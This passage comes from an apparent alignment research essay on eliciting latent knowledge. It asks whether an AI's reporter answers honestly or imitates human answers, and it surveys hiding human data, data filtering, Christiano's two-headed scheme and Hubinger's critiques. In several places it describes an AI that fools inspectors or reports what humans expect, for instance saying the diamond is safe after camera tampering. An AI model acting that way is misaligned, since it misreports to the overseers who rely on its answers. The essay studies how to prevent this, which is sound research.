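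Some of the models did about as well as a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a grammar test, which checks whether a model gives the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability. They did worse than both Llama and people on a broader set of language tasks. Another paper from the same workshop tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. In the main 100-million-word category, no entry beat the previous year's winner.

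These models learn from about as many words as a child does, but with far less computation. The previous year's winner has about 120 million weights, and the organizers retrained it on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At Carlsmith's central rate, a child's brain performs 3.8 × 10²³ operations in twelve years, more than 300,000 times as many. But extra computation alone did not close the gap. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and performance in the text-only categories, though all the entries were tiny compared with a brain.

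A modeler who doesn't know how the brain learns may therefore need more data, more computation or both. Carlsmith found no agreed model of learning in the brain. Some proposed rules adjust a synapse using only the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes about 3 to 5 operations per adjustment. Others resemble gradient descent, which roughly doubles the computation of a network that isn't learning. Still others make random changes and keep those that lead to rewards. These need even less computation per adjustment, but one expert Carlsmith consulted thought they would need more data than people do. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the biologically plausible rules proposed so far work no better than the standard method for training artificial networks, and often worse.

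If the modeler's method needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience as a person, and as much computation per second of experience as the brain performs, the total would rise from 10²⁴ operations to between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸. Training a language model takes less computation than this because it uses much less per word. The 70-billion-weight network took 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations for each training token. A child's brain performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word the child hears, although it is also doing many other things. But the network needed trillions of words written by people, and an AI without access to human text could not train one this way.

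The modeler could instead try out possible learning rules until one produced a realistic adult. If this took 100 complete upbringings, the total would be 10²⁶ operations. The modeler would also need some observations of real people to tell whether an adult was realistic, because a rule could produce a capable adult who made mistakes that real people don't.

### Learning from other people

Showing a simulated child an empty room would take little extra computation. The eye can transmit roughly a billion bits per second, and even if the AI needed 1,000 operations for each bit, this would add only 0.1 percent to the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second. But children learn language, and most of what they know about diamonds and cameras, from other people. To simulate what a parent says, the AI needs a model of the parent, whose knowledge came from earlier parents, teachers and authors.

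Anthropologists use the term *cumulative culture* for knowledge that builds up over generations until it includes more than any one person could have worked out alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, because people keep earlier improvements and add new ones. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich argues that this shared knowledge explains much of our species' success. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that can slowly poison people with cyanide. Communities in the Amazon remove the poison by scraping, grating, washing and boiling the root over several days. The harm from skipping a step may take years to appear, so a person experimenting alone would have little chance of discovering the whole procedure. Researchers disagree about how much such traditions owe to faithful copying and how much to individual reasoning, but on either view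 people inherit a large stock of knowledge.

A simple estimate of the extra computation starts with the number of people who influence a child. Suppose there are 100, each of whom learned from 100 others, and so on. Six steps back this gives 10¹² people, about ten times as many as have ever lived, so the same people must appear many times. If the AI simulates each life once and saves what that person said and wrote, the total is about

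10²⁴ × (1 + P × G)

where P is the number of people in each generation and G is the number of generations.

Simulating the 150 people closest to the child for one generation would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is too low, because those 150 people would have nobody to teach them a language. Simulating 10,000 people in each of 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, would take 2 × 10³⁰ operations and cost about a trillion dollars at the earlier price. Even this assumes that the AI already has the culture of 5,000 years ago, and that 10,000 people at a time could have developed cameras, which is doubtful. Simulating all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would take about 10³⁵ operations, a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution.

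These totals are rough upper limits for each group, since most people contribute little to any one child's knowledge and the AI could model them in less detail. But if a simplified model of a teacher can still produce realistic talk about the world, it is already a human model. The AI could use it to answer whether the diamond is still there, without simulating a childhood.

### When recorded culture is available

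An AI may not have to recompute any of this, because much of human culture exists in books and recordings. The simulated child can learn from a book without anyone simulating its author. Hearing a 100,000-word book read aloud at 160 words a minute takes a little over ten hours, and modeling a brain for that long takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 25,000 times fewer than modeling the author's first thirty years. With enough recorded speech and text, the total falls back to about 10²⁴ operations for one upbringing.

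Recordings can't respond to a child's questions, but this might not matter much. One category of the 2025 BabyLM competition let models learn from feedback from a larger teacher model. Models in that category generally did worse than those trained only on ordinary text. This suggests a learner can pick up a lot from fixed examples, at least in language, though it doesn't show that a child could grow up normally without anyone to talk to.

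The reply fails if developers have removed human writing and recordings from the AI's data. The AI would then have to generate the culture itself, which would take an amount of computation closer to the estimates for many lives. The reply also fails for things that nobody recorded, such as what an experienced guard shows a new one during a night shift.

When the recordings are available, the AI can usually copy people directly from them. Simulating an upbringing would be useful mainly if developers had blocked access to the finished human model but left the recordings in the world model. The AI would then have to simulate only one upbringing, not the rest of human culture.

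The table uses Carlsmith's central rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Every compute estimate except the one for evolution would be up to 100 times lower or higher at the ends of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range.

| What is modeled | Operations | Ratio to the adult's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An adult answering for ten seconds | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| One thirty-year upbringing, with the learning rule and recorded culture supplied | 10²⁴ | 10⁸ |
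| 100 upbringings to find a learning rule | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| One upbringing and the 150 people closest to the child | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| One upbringing by a method that needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| 10,000 people in each of 200 generations | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10²⁵ |

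## Does hiding or separating the human model keep an AI from imitating people?

An AI with no human records would have to simulate many generations of people to rebuild a human model, which would take far too much computation in practice. Developers might try to withhold those records, or let the AI model people but keep the reporter from accessing the human model.

### Keeping information about people away from the AI

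In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI systems that do not model people. Their main reason is that people can check such a system's work more independently. Suppose an AI is to design a transit system for a new city, and inspectors first examine its designs for some invented cities. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also knows what inspectors approve of, the design may look good only because of that knowledge.

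To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one design in ten is bad and the inspectors approve every good one. If 5 percent of the bad designs get past them, 99.4 percent of the approved designs are good. If an AI that models the inspectors gets 90 percent of its bad designs past them, only 91 percent of the approved designs are good, barely better than the 90 percent expected with no inspection. In the vault example, the person watching the predicted footage has the same role as the inspectors.

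Avoiding human models does not completely remove this problem. If developers keep revising an AI until its designs satisfy the inspectors, they may end up with one whose designs fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward deception to be weaker because it acts only when people revise the system. They also worry about programming errors, because an error that reversed an AI's goal would probably do more harm if the goal were about what people want than if it were about solving puzzles.

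One proposal for avoiding human models is to train an AI in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Its proponents admit this would be difficult. Most useful tasks depend on what people want, so it is unclear how to specify them for a system that knows nothing about people. Such a system might also perform worse than its competitors.

In 2021, Christiano considered hiding information for the narrower purpose of stopping a reporter from reusing a human model. He concluded that this was probably not a good approach, but that it might be worth revisiting if others failed.

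### How information about people gets through

Christiano's first objection was that the AI's surroundings would reveal something about how people think. A reporter that used this information might end up somewhere between answering honestly and imitating people.

Experiments in simple simulated environments support the idea that surroundings reveal a lot about people. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed a method that looks at the state in which people have left a place and infers what they want. It could infer which side effects a robot should avoid and how people prefer to arrange things. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents pick up the preferences of people around them without being trained to, and that a program predicting those preferences needs less data if it can use what the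 agents have learned. The vault would offer similar clues, such as a camera pointed at a pedestal, which suggests that somebody judges the diamond's safety by looking at it.

Deleting explicit statements about people would not be enough either, because a model can combine indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models trained on scattered hints about an unnamed city could identify it as Paris. Others trained only on individual coin-flip results could determine whether the coin was biased.

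Christiano also objected to relying on secrecy, because developers would have to keep a fixed set of facts about people hidden from an AI that was getting better at working things out. He had more hope of including other AI systems in the training process to make it too complicated for the AI to predict. Developers could add to that complexity as the AI improved.

It would also be hard to check that the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second network to extract facts about people from the AI's internal activity, and train the AI until the second network failed. But if the second network has enough data and computation, it can learn the facts itself, so its success wouldn't show that the AI contains them. If it has too little, it may miss facts that the AI does contain.

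An AI that predicts people badly might be close to predicting them well, so a low score on a test of predicting people would not be enough to show that it won't imitate them. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models without examples of a particular skill, then restored the examples and measured how much training the models needed to learn it. Among pairs of models that had all scored near the bottom beforehand, the earlier score predicted the faster learner in only 53 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent. A measure of the models' general progress did so in 85 percent.

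### Separating the reporter from the human model

The vault's predictor may need to model people, since thieves and guards appear in the footage. Developers could allow the predictor to do this but prevent the reporter from using the same human model.

A technique for removing dangerous knowledge suggests one way to separate the human model from the rest of a network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of a network's weights for one subject. Text labeled as about that subject changes only the reserved weights. For text labeled as about other subjects, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the network learns to do without them. After training, they set those weights to zero permanently. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, which slowed training on everything else by about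 6 percent. If the method also worked for knowledge of people, the predictor could run with the reserved weights and the reporter without them.

In an appendix on sharing weights, Christiano and colleagues argue that blocking reuse would not solve the problem, because the reporter could still learn to model people by itself, and this might be simpler than answering honestly.

In one illustration of this point, people live in Conway's Game of Life and see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed, while the AI tracks every cell. To answer honestly whether an object is present, the reporter needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, but to imitate the people it needs only their rules for how objects behave. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the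 number of cells, while the rules grow more slowly. A pattern of ten million cells with no regularities takes about ten million bits to specify, but the rule "moves diagonally at speed 1" still takes only a few dozen. With large enough objects, the human simulator is shorter than the direct translator, and it also needs less computation because it doesn't have to check every cell.

Separation could still help if the AI's concepts resemble human ones. By the earlier estimate, matching 10,000 words to an AI's concepts takes about 200,000 bits. A reporter that imitates people might need far fewer bits if it can reuse a human model, but could need far more if it has to build its own. In that case the direct translator would be much shorter, since even a small human model with 100 million weights would hold about 360 million bits, at 3.6 bits per weight.

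But the reporter only has to reproduce people's answers about the vault, which may take much less than a complete human model. Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrate on the reporter that models people independently. They expect this to be the harder problem, and advise against methods that work only if the reporter reuses the predictor's human model.

### What the training answers give away

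Developers still have to train the reporter on questions that people have answered, whatever else they hide or separate. Christiano's most specific objection is that these answers may already contain enough information to infer how people see the world. The AI could then copy people directly, much as a student network copies a teacher, without simulating how they learned. Removing all human data would prevent this, but it would also remove the answers developers need to train a reporter this way.

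The heavy computation needed to simulate an upbringing therefore protects against imitation only if the AI has too few human answers to copy people directly. Chess gives some evidence of how many examples copying takes, because websites have recorded an enormous number of human moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compare how well several chess programs predicted the moves of Lichess players. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself, predicted human moves better than weakened versions of Stockfish, a traditional chess program. But Leela's accuracy was about the same for players of every level, so no version of it captured how players of a particular level behave. Weakening Stockfish did not make it play more like a human, since its strongest version predicted the moves of players at almost every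 level, including fairly weak ones, better than its weaker versions did.

The researchers then trained Maia, a network like Leela's, on human games. It predicted human moves much more accurately than Leela or Stockfish. They made nine versions, each trained on games by players of a different strength, and each was most accurate for players near that level. Training on examples of human play worked much better than relying on knowledge of chess alone, and it didn't require modeling how people learn chess.

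Copying one particular player originally required about 5,000 games, or 1,000 hours of play for a typical person. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 20 games. Its system's accuracy in predicting a player's moves rose from 51.4 to 53.2 percent, about the same gain as the older method achieved with 5,000 games.

The method works only because the system has already learned from many other people. It starts with Maia-2, a model of players at different skill levels, and trains it further on selected players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) puts the requirement at around 2,500 games from each. Without this step, training Maia-2 on 20 games from a new player produced almost no improvement. The original Maia got worse when trained on 1,000 games from one player.

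Language models can also infer a lot about a person from a few examples. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 reactions, written as if by someone with a particular belief, such as that they are incapable. The reactions rarely named the belief. After training, the share of replies the models chose that fitted the belief also rose on other kinds of questions, such as why an event had happened, from about 17 percent to between 31 and 41 percent. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the belief that they are incapable were also about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" as models trained on the opposite belief.

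All ten were existing language models, whose training text presumably included many people with such beliefs. The 343 reactions may only have had to indicate which of the already learned patterns to follow. An AI that had never learned from human text would lack those patterns, as Maia-2 initially lacked a model of individual players.

### A reporter with very few answers

Hiding the human model is most promising when the AI has no human text and only 100 yes-or-no answers. The answers convey at most 100 bits, too few to specify a detailed human model, and simulating human history to obtain one would take far too much computation. But picking out one of the AI's concepts takes only about 20 bits, so 100 answers could in principle be enough to find the one that corresponds to "the diamond is on the pedestal".

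The answers might fit another concept equally well: "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal". The predictor must represent this too, because it forecasts the footage. A reporter that used this concept would say "yes" after a robber had tampered with the camera, just as a human simulator would. It would do so without modeling anyone, so hiding human psychology does nothing to prevent this crude form of imitation.

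Developers could include cases of obvious tampering, where the footage shows a diamond but people can tell from the AI's actions that it is gone. A reporter that only described the footage would get these wrong. A human simulator could still get them right, but it would have to represent which kinds of tampering people notice, and the AI would know little about that. The direct translator would not need this information. With so few answers and such carefully chosen cases, hiding might favor honesty. This conclusion comes from the earlier estimates, and the chess experiments do not test it. The argument also weakens as developers add answers to cover more questions, because each answer provides more information about people.

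### Experiments on filtering training data

Leading AI models are far from this best case because developers train them on enormous amounts of human text. Llama's results in psychology experiments suggest that such models already contain a human model. Developers would have to filter the training data to hide people from them. Researchers have tested filtering on narrower subjects, mostly to prevent misuse.

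O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. These models did no better than chance on the hazardous biology when they were not shown a choice of answers. Their performance on unrelated subjects was not noticeably worse.

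The researchers next trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. But they could use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one. Likewise, an AI that had learned nothing about people in training might still use a psychology textbook in its prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30.

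Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This made medicine much harder for the model to learn afterwards.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Weights in the largest model tested | Training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
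| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | More than 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Less than 0.2 percent of the original number of training tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, using reserved weights | 254 million | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, with active suppression | 1 billion | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |
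| Marosi and Antal | 97 percent of text on the programming language Rust | 7 billion | 2.1 percent of the tokens an unfiltered model needed, to close half the gap |

Methods that remove a subject after a model has learned it are less effective. In the Wikipedia experiment, undoing a standard removal method took only 13 million tokens of further training, compared with 92 million for reserved weights and 85 to 92 million for filtering.

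These figures offer some support for hiding the human model. If a reporter trains on 100,000 question-answer pairs of 500 tokens each, that is 50 million tokens, a sixth as many as the filtered biology models withstood. That might be too few to restore a complete human model. But to imitate people, the reporter needs only the part that predicts what they will conclude about the vault, and all 50 million tokens are about those conclusions.

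Marosi and Antal found that as models improve, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one at the withheld skill, but needs less data to catch up once the examples return. To check whether better models simply learn everything faster, they taught chess models an arbitrary rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the arbitrary rule as for the real chess rule, so they had already learned from other parts of the game much of what the real rule required.

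Some of what the models learned was about people's choices. Chess models trained only on games without a check had never seen anyone respond to one. Yet when the researchers had them rank the legal replies to a check, their top-ranked move was the one the person actually played in 65 to 68 percent of games. For models that had seen checks, the figure was 68 to 71 percent.

### Why knowledge of people is harder to remove

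Marosi and Antal's formula for the effect of filtering helps to explain why some subjects are easier to remove than others. Let f be the share of a skill's own examples that remain in training. Let τ be how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to what its own examples add. Compared with a fully trained model at the same stage of general progress, filtering multiplies the odds of a correct response by

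(f + τ)/(1 + τ)

For responding legally to a check in chess, τ was about 0.15 early in training and 0.015 later. With all the examples removed, f is 0, so the odds fell to 13 percent of the fully trained model's, and later to 1.5 percent. The formula worked without adjustment for this skill and for recalling countries' capitals, but less well for several other skills.

Nobody has measured τ for knowledge of people, but it is probably much larger, because almost everything people write contains some evidence of how they think. A repair manual includes warnings about mistakes readers tend to make, and a court report describes what witnesses failed to notice. If τ were 9, removing every text about psychology would still leave 90 percent of the odds.

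O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as facts about a virus, and poorly for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Knowing what people usually believe or overlook involves many facts, but those facts don't come from a small set of documents.

A technical subject can also have a clear boundary. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. No similar rule separates text that reveals how people think from text that doesn't. Even for hazardous biology, Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier caught 98 percent of the relevant documents only by flagging so many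 irrelevant ones that they made up 56 percent of its selections. Missing relevant documents is also a problem, since Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labeling errors made filtering much less effective.

An AI also needs some knowledge of people to be useful. To answer "Is the diamond still there?", a reporter has to know what people mean by the question, including that a glass copy doesn't count. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones.

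Adding training data may change a model's behavior more effectively than removing data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that filtering out discussion of AI made language models behave badly less often. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well had a far larger effect, cutting the rate of bad behavior on one set of questions from 45 to 9 percent. The experiment did not involve a reporter, and a model that has read about honest AI systems might still give the answers people expect if its training data includes people's mistakes.

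## Can honest answering be made as cheap to learn as imitating people?

Developers could leave the human model in place instead of hiding it, and change the training method so that a reporter gains no advantage from reusing it. Christiano proposed such a method in 2021, using the description of honest answering to shorten the description of people. An AI with an honest reporter might then take no more bits to specify than one whose reporter imitates people.

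### The two-headed scheme

A *head* is the last part of a network. It turns shared internal results into one kind of output. In Christiano's scheme, an AI has one world model and two heads that answer questions. One is a direct translator, which answers honestly. The other is a human simulator, which imitates people's answers by reusing the world model's representation of people.

Christiano illustrates the scheme with invented sizes. The world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. The imitating head takes only 1,000 more, enough to specify which part of the world model predicts what a person would answer. The honest head takes 10,000, because its description has to include how words correspond to things in the world model. Training that selects for short descriptions would therefore produce the imitating head, at a total of N + 1,000 bits, rather than the honest one, at N + 10,000.

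But an AI with an honest head describes language twice. The head contains the meanings of words, and so do the people in the world model, who usually use those words correctly. The scheme avoids this repetition by specifying the AI in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, but allow only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of training questions. These must be questions that people answer correctly.

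The condition in the second stage saves bits because it rules out most versions of the people. Suppose describing the people took 20 bits, which allows about a million versions. If the heads agreed in only one version out of 1,024, about 1,024 versions would remain, and ten bits would pick one out. The saving is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the fraction of versions in which the heads agree.

Christiano assumes that a randomly chosen version of the people would use language correctly with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as the chance that 10,000 random bits would form a correct honest head. The condition then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

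(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is exactly as long as the description of an AI that only imitates people. Christiano does not expect the saving to exceed the length of the honest head, because the network could always make the heads agree by copying one into the other. So at best, the scheme removes the advantage of imitation.

A training program would need far too much computation if it searched from scratch for the best second half for every first half it tried. Christiano hoped the program could adjust both halves together, since a small change in the first half should change the best second half only slightly.

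### Breaking the tie

To give honesty an advantage, Christiano would label the training questions in two ways. In the ordinary process, a person watches the footage and answers. In the careful process, people also check other records, compare several people's answers and get help from AI systems. The two heads have to agree on a small set of questions, all of which the ordinary process answers correctly. The head that gives the AI's answers also has to be right on a larger set, which adds questions where the careful process caught a mistake in the ordinary answer.

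The AI might still learn to imitate the careful process, which Christiano supposes would take 2,000 bits. The table compares the possible pairs of heads.

| Head that gives the answers | Other head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates ordinary answers | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Imitates careful answers | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
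| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Imitates careful answers | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Imitates careful answers | Imitates careful answers | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

An AI that gives ordinary human answers no longer fits the data, and the shortest option in the table pairs an honest head with one that imitates ordinary answers. The table omits a pair with one head imitating careful answers and the other imitating ordinary ones. Describing these two imitators takes at least 2,000 bits, so the honest pair remains shorter if the imitators' agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits. Christiano expects the saving to be small, because careful labelers usually confirm the ordinary answer.

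Christiano calls this a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". One doubtful assumption is that the careful process takes more bits to imitate than the ordinary one. The hope is that the AI systems helping the labelers would be as large as the AI in training, which could not easily simulate something its own size.

The labels must also be free of mistakes that the AI can predict, since Friedl and colleagues proved that learnable mistakes make the simulator the only optimal system. If everyone who labels a video overlooks a partly hidden chair, for example, their mistake favors imitation only if the AI can tell that the chair is there. To avoid mistakes that favor imitation, Christiano suggests having the AI propose pairs of answers and training only on pairs where people are confident that one answer is better.

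### When the people in the model learn to speak

The saving depends on how rare correct speakers are among the people that the second stage could produce. Christiano acknowledges that the argument fails if "random world models actually induce a better prior over language use". This would be the case if a randomly chosen world were more likely to contain correct speakers than random bits were to form a correct honest head. Christiano's extreme example is a model that follows physics from the Big Bang until beings with language evolve.

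A model of human learning could have a similar effect. Suppose the second stage specifies a learning rule instead of describing adults directly, and the children in the modeled world learn to speak from what they see and hear. Many different learning rules might produce adults who call a diamond a diamond. The probability of correct speech might then be 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is an illustration, not one of Christiano's. The condition would save only 500 bits, for a total of

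(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 500) = N + 10,500

Honest answering would take 9,500 more bits to describe than imitation. Including the imitating head would also make the description 500 bits longer than that of an AI with only an honest head.

The scheme therefore benefits if modeling the learning process is too slow to use. Simulating one upbringing takes about 10²⁴ operations by the central estimate, and the training program would have to compare many versions of the people. A fixed limit on computation would restrict it to versions that describe adults more directly, and correct speakers might be as rare among these as Christiano assumes.

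A short rule that is quick to apply, such as "adults use words as the people in the recordings do", could also make correct speech likely, without simulating an upbringing. If the first half of the world model already contained recordings of English speech, this rule could make most versions of the people correct speakers, and the condition would again save little. The recordings would have to be in the second half, so that the condition could shorten their description too.

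Christiano thought cases like the Big Bang example would be harmless if developers combined the scheme with *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI, but he did not explain why in the proposal.

### If human concepts are simple

Christiano later described a different difficulty, that imitation might be simpler than honesty even if the AI had no other reason to model people. An honest reporter needs a translation from the AI's world model to the human one, whereas an imitator needs only a description of the human world model, which it uses to interpret the predicted footage.

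Which reporter is shorter depends on how many bits the human world model takes. This model describes the same world as the AI's, so requiring the two to make similar predictions in ordinary cases rules out many possible human models. If people also found their concepts by searching for simple models that predict well, then training that rewards short descriptions would tend to find the same concepts. If the translation took 10,000 bits and the human world model took only 3,000 beyond the AI's own model, the imitator would be 7,000 bits shorter. The two-headed scheme would not remove this difference, because both kinds of AI could use people's answers to shorten the description of the people.

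This objection holds even if human learning takes too much computation to model. In the objection, learning is only a reason to expect that the concepts people end up with have a short direct description, which a reporter could use without simulating how anyone acquired them.

Christiano was not confident in the argument. The translation might be short, which is more likely if different learners arrive at the same concepts. It might also determine much of the human world model, so that the bits used to specify it would reduce the bits needed elsewhere.

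Another possible solution relies on honest answers changing gradually when the world does. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses the 197 entries in a contest for ways to elicit latent knowledge, gives an example. A thief repeatedly covers the camera with a screen that shows a false picture of the room, taking half as long each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of video. The last visible attempt and the first invisible one are almost the same event, so an honest reporter describes them similarly, but a human simulator changes its answer abruptly.

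Developers could penalize such jumps if they could tell which situations are close together, but they may not be able to tell this from the predictor's internal numbers. For instance, if the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning.

### Hubinger's problems and repairs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who worked on the scheme with Christiano, analyzed it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Hubinger first asks whether honesty needs so many extra bits, since the honest head might get the meanings of words from the world model's description of people. This could work, but not if the model describes people neuron by neuron, because the head would have no easy way to find the meanings. If the model instead describes how people reason in words, including their errors, the simplest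 way to reuse that description would copy the errors too.

If an AI rebuilt its model of a human by simulating how a brain learns, that model would probably describe neurons. An imitating head could use it by asking the simulated person a question and reading the answer, but an honest head would still need its own account of what the words mean.

Hubinger also points out that an imitator can exploit the scheme. The first stage can impose any condition on the second by using the bits needed to state it. An imitator might require its world model to be logically consistent. An honest AI could add the same requirement, but the savings from consistency and from agreement between its heads might overlap. Suppose consistency saves 50,000 bits and agreement saves 10,000, but 4,000 of these are the same bits. The honest AI then saves 56,000 bits, only 6,000 more than the imitator, which is not enough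 to offset its 10,000-bit head.

In a more serious version of this problem, an imitator could use the training data by requiring the world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. This requirement takes few bits to state but could determine most of the world model, including how people use language, so agreement between the heads would save almost no additional bits. Hubinger thinks this is probably the most damaging problem for the original scheme.

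One repair is to require agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. But people cannot answer every possible question correctly, so the condition has to exclude questions they would not understand. The second stage could then fill in a model of people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". The condition would then exclude every question and save no bits. Hubinger considers this basically fatal to this version.

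The second stage could also fill in people whose choices keep the world simple. For example, predicting what someone would do after living for a million years is hard. A model can avoid this problem by containing only people who would never choose to live that long.

Hubinger suggests partial repairs for most of these problems:

- Conditions could apply in several rounds, so that the honest head's description would also become shorter once the world model had to be consistent.
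- The training program could avoid rewarding versions of the people that make honest answers simpler. By Hubinger's calculation, one way of doing this would give the intended model a factor-of-two advantage, which might not be enough.
- A list of basic questions could replace the test of what people understand, if the list took few bits to specify without a human model.
- A network whose two parts could grow as needed might avoid the extra bits required to divide the AI between the stages.

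None of these is a complete solution. The original scheme remains vulnerable to conditions based on the training data, and the version without the data still needs a reliable way to identify questions that people should be able to answer.

### Letting the training program fill in the reporter

Christiano and colleagues generalized the scheme so that a condition could shorten the reporter as well as the world model. Suppose the predictor represents everything as quarks, so that a full definition of a diamond might be very long. The reporter could instead specify a few things people know about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and the training program could search for a pattern of quarks that fits. Other known facts about diamonds would then serve as checks. A human simulator might need more bits, because it has to include all the facts that people use in their answers.

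The difficulty is ruling out "whatever people believe is a diamond", which may fit the same facts. Training could search for a short condition that excludes it, but nobody knows whether such a condition exists.

Christiano and colleagues would combine this approach with a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator depends on its own predictor's representations, so it gives nonsense answers when paired with most others. A human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, which any predictor of the vault provides. The direct translator therefore contains more information about its predictor, which developers could use to shorten the predictor's description.

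A human simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its predictor and giving nonsense answers when used with any other predictor. The description takes few extra bits if the predictor is large but follows simple rules, as in the Game of Life. The part of the predictor that models people doesn't give honesty an advantage either, because both reporters fully determine how people answer questions, so any advantage has to come from the rest of the predictor.

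### Penalizing computation time

Developers could also penalize the time a reporter takes to answer. A human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning even for a single question, whereas a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

The advantage may reverse as predictors grow. A simple human simulator needs the same amount of computation whatever the predictor's size, but a direct translator may have to examine more and more of the predictor. By the earlier estimate, modeling a person's ten-second answer takes 10¹⁶ operations. If the translator performs 100 operations on each of the predictor's variables, it is ten times faster than simulation at 10¹³ variables (10¹⁵ operations) but ten times slower at 10¹⁵ variables (10¹⁷ operations).

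Christiano and colleagues reply that human reasoning may not take a fixed amount of computation. Working out exactly what evidence implies can be practically impossible, so a simulator of good human reasoning should give better answers the longer it runs. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation, and this advantage may grow with the predictor.

This helps only if the training questions are hard enough that a quick simulator gets some wrong but the translator gets them right. Encrypted messages would not work, because neither reporter could read them. Replacing the simulator with the translator would also have to be a better way to save time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could build such a dataset.

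Hubinger is more skeptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A strong enough penalty on time favors a table of memorized answers, which is fast but useless for new questions. Developers would also have to penalize length, and the direct translator might then lose because its description is longer. Penalizing the number of logic gates in a circuit would cover both length and computation, so developers wouldn't have to choose a balance between them. Hubinger sees no clear reason to expect the resulting balance to favor honesty, but no strong reason to rule it out.

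A time penalty could also make an AI worse at predicting the world. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to predict balls bouncing in a box, but in training each ball collides only with its close neighbors. The fastest model checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem.

A time penalty could be much more effective against a reporter that simulates human learning, provided that the penalty is proportional to time and the reporter cannot save the simulated adult for reuse. A logarithmic penalty would add only about 27 bits if simulating the upbringing took 100 million times as many operations as simulating a ten-second answer. Neither penalty would rule out a reporter that already had a fast model of a human.

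### Other ways to favor an honest reporter

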